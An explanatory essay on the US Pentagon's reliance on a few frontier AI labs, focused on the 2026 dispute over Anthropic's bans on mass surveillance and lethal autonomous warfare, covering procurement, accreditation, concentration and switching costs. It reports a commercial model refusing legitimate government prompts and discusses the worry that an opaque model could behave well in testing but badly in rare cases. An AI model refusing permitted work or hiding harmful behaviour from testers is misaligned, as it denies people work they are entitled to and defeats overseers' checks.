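# Government dependence on a few frontier AI labs, and what happens when a supplier sets ethical limits

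## How governments come to depend on a few AI developers

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments use these models to sift intelligence, draft plans, support cyber operations and do office work. Only a handful of companies make them, so a defence ministry that builds its work around one model is exposed to that company's outages, business decisions and contract terms.

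The best-documented case of this dependence is in the United States. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) keeps secret information on classified networks that have no connection to the public internet. Until early 2026, the only frontier model publicly known to run on those networks was Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. The two fell out in February 2026 because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, while Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then ordered Claude off its systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying it was a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model"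 before the dispute.

### What the models do

A large language model learns patterns from large amounts of text and generates text or software code. When connected to other programs, it can also work as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In intelligence work, these models have so far been used mainly for reading. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude turned large flows of unstructured information into readable summaries. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

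The Department of War plans to use AI more broadly. In its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work on faster combat simulation and on agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it). The contract terms covering Claude's military use that month already permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

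Most of the people involved use AI for ordinary paperwork. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI work, opened in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal is still limited. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox.

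### Why few companies can supply one

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, the data centres and electricity to run them, and researchers whom every lab is trying to hire. The Department of War strategy refers to "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in American AI, and Hegseth plans to draw on that money through partnerships. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also allows agencies to develop models internally where commercial ones do not suit, but to keep up with the labs, a ministry would have to keep spending as they do.

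Keeping up is the hard part, because the lead changes hands every month or, in Michael's view, maybe every week. Hegseth's strategy therefore requires the newest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion in future purchases. The rule narrows the choice of suppliers, since a buyer that insists on frontier models for everything excludes sellers whose models are good enough for many tasks. Plenty of summarising and form-filling, for example, would run perfectly well on a year-old model or on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that customers can run it themselves.

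### From a finished model to a classified network

A lab with a good model and a willing customer still has several gates to pass, and the order varies from case to case.

A company needs its own clearance before its staff can handle classified information. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires, among other things, that the company have enough cleared employees, pose no unacceptable risk to national security, and not be under foreign control to a degree that would conflict with the national interest. A Department of Defense timetable allows about 45 days for documents and a first review. Clearances for key staff then average 56 days at the secret level and 80 at top secret, and a company whose foreign ownership raises concerns can spend about a year resolving that alone. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. Many applicants have trouble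 with the forms. According to agency figures reported by JD Supra and current in 2024, the responsible agency rejected more than half of sponsorship packages and 70% of packages for initial or upgraded clearances.

Next, the model needs somewhere to run. A product must have a security approval, called accreditation, before it can operate on any government network, and the Pentagon grades cloud environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Few labs want to build data centres to that standard, so they reach government networks through cloud companies that already hold the approvals. FedScoop has described this pattern across the federal government. Anthropic offers its classified models on Amazon's cloud, AWS, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*.

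Governments often get a lab's model through a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract and builds other firms' products into what it delivers. For Claude, this was Palantir, a data-analysis company, which Anthropic credited with integrating the model into "mission workflows on classified networks". The arrangement gives a lab quick access to users it could not reach alone. It also means that the lab's contract terms reach the Pentagon through another company's contract, and that replacing the model also involves the contractor's engineers.

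A model must then be tested and approved. According to the California District Court, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before it goes into operation, giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its behaviour with earlier baselines and human answers. The lab responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises the evaluation. Each new version replaces the old one entirely, so the process starts again with every release. Hegseth's strategy lists testing and operating approvals among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement that is not in statute. He has a point about speed, but these tests are also the government's best protection against a model that behaves differently from the last one.

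All this explains how the Pentagon could sign four suppliers but in practice have only one. In July 2025 it made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Eight months later Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on its classified systems, which Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites as evidence of the company's value to the military.

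The unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, had the same lag. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took more than eight months to go from announcement to use, against a target of 30 days. Officials said in December 2025 that the two models would soon join Google's Gemini on the site. By February, Breaking Defense (2026) was counting all three as part of it, while noting that approval for secret and top secret data was "a much higher hurdle". In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to start in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Officials announced on 31 August that staff could use both new models (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's arrival followed "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

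Approval does come faster under pressure. In September 2026 Michael said that the Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". But soldiers may not be able to use a model as soon as it is announced. When the Pentagon named eight companies for its secret and top secret networks in May 2026, some were still finalising contracts, and officials gave no date for the models' arrival, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

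### Measuring concentration

Counting suppliers treats a company with a tenth of the work as equal to one with nearly all of it. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead, which the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines as the sum of the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², with each share s in per cent.

The index is 100² = 10,000, its maximum, when one supplier has all the business. With four suppliers at 25% each, it is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If the four instead have 70, 10, 10 and 10%, it is 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. In the last example that number is about 1.9, although the buyer has four suppliers.

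The Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. A market split equally among five firms scores 2,000 and one split equally among six scores 1,667, so a market needs at least six suppliers to fall below that threshold. The threshold is meant for judging mergers and has no official standing in defence buying, but it gives an idea of how much more concentrated frontier AI is than a competition lawyer would like.

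The Herfindahl-Hirschman index depends on what the shares measure. For the Pentagon in the second half of 2025, it is 2,500 if each of the four July agreements gets equal weight, but 10,000 if the shares are of frontier models in use on classified networks, because there was only one. The second figure is the relevant one for anyone worried about an operation failing within a week.

The index also doesn't account for links between suppliers, which are often present in AI. Suppose four labs each have a 5% chance of being unavailable in a given month. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all four at once is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If all four run on the same accredited cloud, and that cloud has a 1% chance of failing that month, the chance rises to at least one in 100. Even without an outage, the government could lose access to all four if the cloud company lost its accreditation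 or got into its own dispute with the government.

The eight companies on the May 2026 list were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Michael presented the list as "diversity of supply" and acknowledged that it mixed model companies with infrastructure companies. Only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX supply the models on GenAI.mil. Such a list counts a lab and the cloud provider that hosts its models as two entries, even though together they give the user one working system.

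### Switching cost and hold-up

Switching cost is everything a customer pays or loses in moving from one supplier to another, including lost time and poorer work. With AI models, replacing the software accounts for little of it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". Rebuilding each integration, getting the new model through security review and retraining people take longer. Users learn through trial and error which of a model's answers need a second look. After a switch from Claude, they will still be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones, and Kahn worries that in the first weeks they will trust the new model too readily.

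Switching models also gets harder as use deepens. An analyst who pastes reports into a chat window can change models in an afternoon, but a headquarters that has built planning agents around one model's behavior has to test and rebuild them all. To limit this work, Hegseth's strategy requires modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for an outside firm to connect a new component without the prime contractor's help. That should make the engineering cheaper but will do little to reduce retraining.

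High switching costs allow what economists call hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to change the terms. Suppose a supplier's new restriction costs the buyer 5 units a month in lost work, and switching suppliers would cost 60 units. The buyer would recover the cost of switching after 60 ÷ 5 = 12 months. A buyer that needs the system for only eight more months loses 40 units by staying and 60 by switching, so it stays, and the supplier loses nothing by imposing the restriction. Slow accreditation gives the supplier more leverage. If the replacement spends six months in testing, the buyer works under the restriction during that time as well, and the break-even point moves to month 18.

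The standard remedy is a second source, another supplier that the customer keeps ready to do the same job. Suppose readiness costs 1 unit a month and cuts the cost of switching from 60 units to 15. If leaving saves the buyer 5 units a month, it now breaks even in three months. Over two years the buyer pays 24 units for readiness and saves 45 if it has to switch, so on these figures alone a second source is worth having only if the chance of a switch is above about 53%. This may be part of why a purchasing office on good terms with its supplier does not keep one. But the calculation omits a good deal. A supplier has less to gain by pressing for better terms if it knows the customer can leave, and losing the only model in the middle of an operation would cost far more than 5 units a month.

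Hold-up can also work against the lab. Once a lab has paid to develop a product it can sell to only one kind of buyer, that buyer can come back and ask for more. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a set of models created "exclusively for U.S. national security customers".

In 2026 each party accused the other of roughly this. Hegseth declared that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Anthropic alleged in its complaint that the Pentagon had accepted the company's two limits before demanding their removal. Neither accusation fits the textbook definition well. Anthropic's limits had always been in its military terms, so it was not imposing a new condition on a customer that already depended on it, though the limits mattered much more once the military relied on Claude. The Pentagon made its demand while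 negotiating a new deployment on GenAI.mil, when a buyer would normally ask for new terms. Its threat to penalise Anthropic for refusing is harder to describe as ordinary bargaining.

### Four ways a supplier can fail the state

Talk of "vendor lock" tends to run together several problems that need different remedies.

A supplier may be unable to supply because it goes bankrupt, suffers an outage or loses an approval, or because its models fall behind. Michael gave an example of this when he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's one model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". A second supplier directly addresses this problem, as long as it doesn't use the same cloud as the first.

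A supplier may also be able to supply a model but refuse to. The effect on the customer depends on who controls the running copy. The California District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. If the supplier refuses in that situation, the customer still has a working model, but it slowly goes out of date. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, in which the company deploys through the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems and has its own cleared staff involved. This gives the supplier more control in a dispute.

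A supplier can also keep supplying a product but limit how the customer uses it. It can do this through a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The model itself may also refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. When a refusal comes from training, engineers have to change it, because renegotiating the contract will not remove it. With either kind of limit, a second supplier helps only if its limits are different. OpenAI describes its red lines, the uses it will not permit on any terms, as "generally shared by several other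 frontier labs". If that is right, a government could buy from all of these labs and still face the same limits.

Finally, the product may change. A new version can be worse at a task that the old one did well, or somebody can tamper with the model. Michael warned in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic might alter Claude's behaviour during a military operation. The district court rejected this in August, pointing out that deployed models are static and that the Pentagon can test each replacement. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruling in a parallel case, found it reasonable for the defense secretary to treat Claude as a supply chain risk (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). The obvious defence is to freeze a tested copy, but that is hard to reconcile with a rule that the newest model must arrive within 30 days.

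President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 addresses most of this list through contracts. It tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That clearly covers a supplier that switches a system off or quietly changes it. Whether a usage policy also counts as "preventing use" is an important question, and the answer is less clear. A contract clause cannot help when a supplier has nothing to deliver, so the memorandum also gives agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

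## Claude on US classified networks, 2024 to early 2026

The Pentagon came to rely on Claude over about twenty months, and nearly always got the model through other companies. In June 2024 Anthropic put two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, in the marketplace that Amazon's cloud business runs for the US intelligence agencies. It also relaxed its usage policy so that, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting sabotage campaigns or giving warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its general bans on weapons work, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 it had loosened its restrictions a fair amount, and its terms for the military also allowed offensive cyber operations.

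Claude became available on the military's secret networks in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. Users access it through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects to a copy of Claude on Amazon's model-hosting service, inside Palantir's secure infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reported that Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies that already held Impact Level 6 accreditation.

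### Clearance, Claude Gov and the cloud approvals

Anthropic also sought approval as a company, and after 18 months of vetting, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not at the time regard Anthropic's two usage limits as a security risk.

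In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Anthropic announced the models that June and said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed them. They refuse to work with classified material less often than the commercial models do, and they better handle defence documents, cybersecurity data and strategically important languages. The reduction in refusals probably mattered most in daily work, because a model that often refuses classified material is of little use to analysts who work only with such material.

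Claude Gov also has weaker safeguards than the commercial service. On the commercial service, Anthropic's software can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The Claude Gov version gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If a military user broke the usage policy, Anthropic would only find out if someone else reported it.

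In June 2025 Claude received approval for unclassified work under FedRAMP High, the top tier of the federal government's shared cloud-security programme, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. This came seven months after the Palantir announcement because an approval for secret data on one platform does not carry over to ordinary office systems on another. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, as available, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models as possible later additions.

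### Four equal agreements and one usable model

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The labs were to help the Pentagon build AI agents for a range of military and office tasks (CDAO, 2025). The widely quoted $200 million was the most the Pentagon could spend under each agreement, not a guaranteed payment. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. The company was to build prototypes, adapt them to defence data and help the Pentagon anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. A month later Anthropic announced a separate deal with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to civilian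 agencies, Congress and the courts.

The four labs were now equal on paper, but an award of this kind does not accredit a model or connect it to any system, and Claude had been in Palantir's classified software since the previous November. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Emil Michael's later explanation of why he could not simply switch on the other labs' models. He said classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but far fewer are available on classified networks.

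The Pentagon had also been negotiating with the other labs mainly about unclassified use, according to Built In, a technology news site. Reuters (2026) reported that in February 2026, seven months after the awards, it was still pressing AI companies to make their tools available on classified networks. Claude's quality may also have been a factor. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok could need months to come close to Claude for military work. This is weak evidence, because the article does not identify the insiders or give test results.

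### Was Claude really the only one?

Many news reports called Claude the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Built In described it as the only model "permitted for classified uses". *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026, Bloomberg Government) reported that until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

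Neither statement can be literally true. In January 2025, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, had authorisation for the government's Top Secret cloud. The models included GPT-4o, which DefenseScoop described as the foundation of ChatGPT. Phillips (2025), a Microsoft vice president, added in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that the Pentagon had approved the service at Impact Level 6 in early February. Palantir, the company that had brought Claude onto classified networks, was an early adopter of the OpenAI service on both the Secret and Top Secret clouds. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) covered the approval when Microsoft announced it.

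It is much harder to find evidence that the military did anything important with OpenAI's models there. Phillips gives no example of a classified operation. CSIS found that Anthropic had supplied the language model for the Pentagon's main targeting software up to the spring of 2026. Michael's admission that the Pentagon had relied on a single model supports this. He had a reason to stress that reliance, because he was arguing for more suppliers, but it was also embarrassing for a senior Pentagon official to admit.

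Scientific American was more careful, calling Claude the only large language model "publicly known to be operating" in that environment. Palantir's use of the OpenAI service casts some doubt even on this. The evidence best supports the claim that Claude was the only frontier model the military is publicly known to have relied on for classified operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed less than many reporters did. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy on classified networks, which does not mean it was the only one.

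The correction makes little difference to how exposed the Pentagon was. If OpenAI's models had handled a tenth of the classified work, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would have been 90² + 10² = 8,200 instead of 10,000. But the correction does change the explanation for that exposure. At least one rival's models had had security approval for a year before the February 2026 break, but they had not been built into the software Pentagon staff used.

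### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Once a copy of Claude is on a classified network, Anthropic can no longer alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. Most of the public evidence for this comes from declarations by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, and by its chief science officer. Neither is a neutral witness, but the government had good reason to contradict them and, as the district court noted, offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model.

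A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters. The computer reads these numbers to answer a prompt but does not change them, so the copy in use after six months is the same one that passed testing. Michael had warned that Claude might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed copy does not learn from new data, although its knowledge becomes dated.

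The government had a better argument about new versions of the model, each of which completely replaces the old one once the Pentagon has tested it. Its lawyers said in court that because AI systems are so opaque, a supplier could slip in a harmful change that would be hard to detect. This worry is reasonable, because a model could behave well in every situation the testers think of and badly in a rare one they miss. But it applies to every lab's models. According to the district court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, and it produced no evidence that its own testing was inadequate. Anthropic still lost the parallel case that September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

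A lab that sells to classified users through an isolated cloud will probably learn very little about how they use its models. Anthropic cannot see how the government uses its models, and Microsoft told customers of its Top Secret cloud that OpenAI would not have access to their prompts or the models' answers.

### Where the military used Claude

Anthropic has confirmed broad uses of Claude, which Amodei listed as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Public evidence of its use in particular missions comes largely from unnamed sources and is much stronger for Iran than for Venezuela.

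#### The Maven Smart System

Palantir builds Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. An officer can then select one, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result. CSIS reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates, from Palantir's claims about growth, that it had roughly 80,000 a year later.

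Language models were added to the system late. Palantir's documentation and a former chief technology officer of the programme say they let staff question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and work out possible courses of action. The link to Claude is well established. Palantir announced in 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's.

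Experts disagree about how much Claude contributes to choosing targets. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) argues that Claude is an add-on, because Maven was combining data and assessing bomb damage before large language models existed. It says Claude does not recommend targets but helps operators work with the parts of Maven that do. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a larger role for Claude. It says Palantir merged Claude with Maven to give users "enhanced targeting options", and that commanders use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. Both accounts could be true if Maven's older components rank the targets and Claude answers operators' questions.

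The best-known figure on targeting speed comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024 that were largely over before Palantir brought in Claude. In those exercises, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The only public figure for language models alone is a fivefold increase in targeting speed, which an unnamed official gave to the journalist Katrina Manson for a book on Maven.

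#### Venezuela, January 2026

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. On 13 February the *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the operation had used Claude through Palantir. Reuters repeated the claim in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it. An Anthropic spokesperson would not say whether any operation had used Claude, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'*. The spokesperson added that all use had to comply with Anthropic's policies and that the company worked with its partners to ensure this. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so it relies heavily on what its partners tell it when it gives that assurance.

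The court record contains some indirect support for the Venezuela report. In his March 2026 memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations", a complaint that became part of the wider dispute. This is good evidence that the military used Claude in a live operation, though he did not name it. The Venezuela report is probably right, but the public evidence for it comes mainly from one newspaper's anonymous sources. Nobody has said publicly what Claude was used for. It could have helped plan the raid or merely summarised documents.

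#### Iran, from February 2026

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command used Claude in the strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, 2026). The *Washington Post* reported that the military used Maven with Claude built in to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (reprinted in The News, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). Two of the *Post*'s three sources familiar with Maven said that most parts of the military used the combination daily and would keep using it until a replacement arrived.

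Two newspapers reported from their own sources that the military used Claude in Iran, so there is little reason to doubt it. The details are less certain. The *Post* also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. But "the system" means Maven as a whole, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* noted in early March that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using Claude. In the on-the-record remarks that Klare quotes, neither Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, nor Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, mentions Claude. Cooper referred to "a variety of advanced AI tools", and Stanley described what Maven does.

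On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and a preliminary American inquiry found that intelligence records had not been updated to reflect the change. Klare considers it unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. Defense One blames the pace of the process, in which Maven produced targets faster than people could check them. No published evidence connects Claude to the strike. Even if Claude had been involved, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not have applied, because Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target.

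## The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" demand and Anthropic's refusal

During the negotiations, Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's usage limits had obstructed a military operation. The two sides were arguing mainly about possible future military uses and who should decide whether to allow them.

The dispute began after Emil Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. Fine Day Radio reported that he reviewed existing contracts, some from the Biden years, and thought some of Anthropic's terms were too restrictive. In September, the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon first insisted on an "all lawful uses" term then. Such a term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. It would also have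 covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors.

Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, in the same Department of War memorandum that set the 30-day rule for new models. He told his acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting a model to do reliably what people intend). For a few uses, Anthropic judged the risks of imperfect alignment to be greater. The memorandum probably left Michael less room to compromise, since any limit he accepted would now be an exception to his boss's written policy.

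Michael and Amodei traded emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March, in an exchange that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found consistently respectful. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the military. The public exchange was harsher. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", while Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The emails became public in the summer. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) describes the underlying fight as a dispute over who decides how the military uses frontier AI.

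### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The district court's account of the facts does not list the restrictions Anthropic agreed to drop.

Both bans are narrower than they may sound. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, which he called vital. The surveillance ban applied to Americans at home and did not restrict lawful foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

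#### Autonomous weapons and reliability

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude is not reliable enough for them. A language model can make confident mistakes, and a mistake in choosing a target could kill civilians or American troops. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted. This limit therefore looks temporary, although he did not say how reliable the models would have to be for Anthropic to lift it.

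The Pentagon's best argument is that some attacks would leave very little time to respond. Michael gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds, according to SecurityWeek. He was thinking of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with some of its interceptors in orbit. He told Pirate Wires that nobody can station a person in space to aim the interceptors, and that AI might help tell a warhead from a decoy or choose which weapon to fire. He also said the military was writing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk.

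Missile defence is a good case for autonomy, partly because the target is a machine. But Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable on this point, so the two sides may have hardly disagreed about his best example. Weapons that choose people as targets are a harder case, and there the evidence about Claude matters more. Anthropic's claim that its own product is unreliable is more believable because a company has little commercial reason to say so. But the military is better placed to judge how much unreliability is acceptable, because that depends on what happens if the weapon isn't used, which the military knows far more about.

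#### Surveillance and outdated law

Anthropic's case against mass surveillance rests mostly on what the law already allows. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself. Investigators have always been able to combine such records for one suspect, but the labour involved limited how many people they could watch. AI removes most of that limit. Amodei warned that it could assemble a comprehensive picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

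Michael denied that the Pentagon wanted any such thing. "We don't want people's privacy intruded," he told Pirate Wires. That doesn't explain why he could not put the ban in the contract. The government could fairly answer that "mass surveillance" is vague. Legitimate counterintelligence work often touches Americans, and analysts who already have to follow privacy law would also have to guess what a supplier meant by "mass". On this argument, Congress should fill any gaps in the law.

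Anthropic's reply is hard to rebut, however. If some kinds of surveillance are legal but shouldn't be, a promise to do only what is legal doesn't protect against them. The two sides could agree about current law and still disagree about the clause. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Congress caused the fight by not setting rules for military AI. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), he argues that with such rules Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military. This is plausible, but the Pentagon needed a contract within weeks, and Congress was not going to pass a law by then.

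### Should a supplier have a veto?

Fortune (2026) quoted Michael's bluntest version of the Pentagon's case, that a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things". The more serious version is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a programme, but neither can do much about the judgment of a company's executives. If the Pentagon accepts one lab's moral terms, it will find it harder to refuse another's, and commanders would then have to remember a different list of forbidden uses for each model.

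Amodei agreed that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that the company wanted no part in operational decisions. Anthropic also accepted throughout that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

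A limit that both sides agree to before delivery differs from a right to interrupt a battle, and Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the military did with a deployed model. But somebody has to decide whether a given use counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". If the two sides disagreed, Anthropic could accuse the Pentagon of breach or withhold its next model, and being able to do so would give it leverage even if it never did.

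A supplier's terms constrain a customer more when the customer can't switch to another supplier. An army that dislikes one truck maker's terms can buy from another, and nobody calls the first maker's terms a veto. In February 2026 the Pentagon had no other frontier model ready to take over Claude's classified work, so Anthropic's terms constrained it much more than they would have in a competitive market. The government's complaint was strongest where its own purchasing decisions had left it with one supplier.

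### The missile and the telephone call

The most damaging claim about Anthropic is that the Pentagon would have had to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its red lines. Michael wrote in a court declaration of 24 March that Anthropic's leaders told him this at a negotiating meeting on 4 December. In his earlier memorandum recommending the designation, he had called it a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

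Press accounts of the exchange differ. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) placed it in early December and reported that Amodei's answer to a question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States outraged Michael. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the meeting took place in January, that the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and that Amodei replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call. These may be two meetings, or one that somebody misremembered. The accounts of what Amodei said come from the Pentagon's side.

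Anthropic stated in its brief that it never asked for an approval role. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Michael later told interviewers that when he put a scenario to Anthropic, such as the hypersonic missile or a swarm of drones, the company would offer an exception for it. If that exception were already in the contract, no one would need to call Anthropic during an attack.

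Michael objected that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict what he would need next. This is a better argument than the telephone story. Wars produce situations that no negotiator thought of, and a contract with a list of exceptions fails in those situations. It would also be absurd to have to call Anthropic with 90 seconds to spare.

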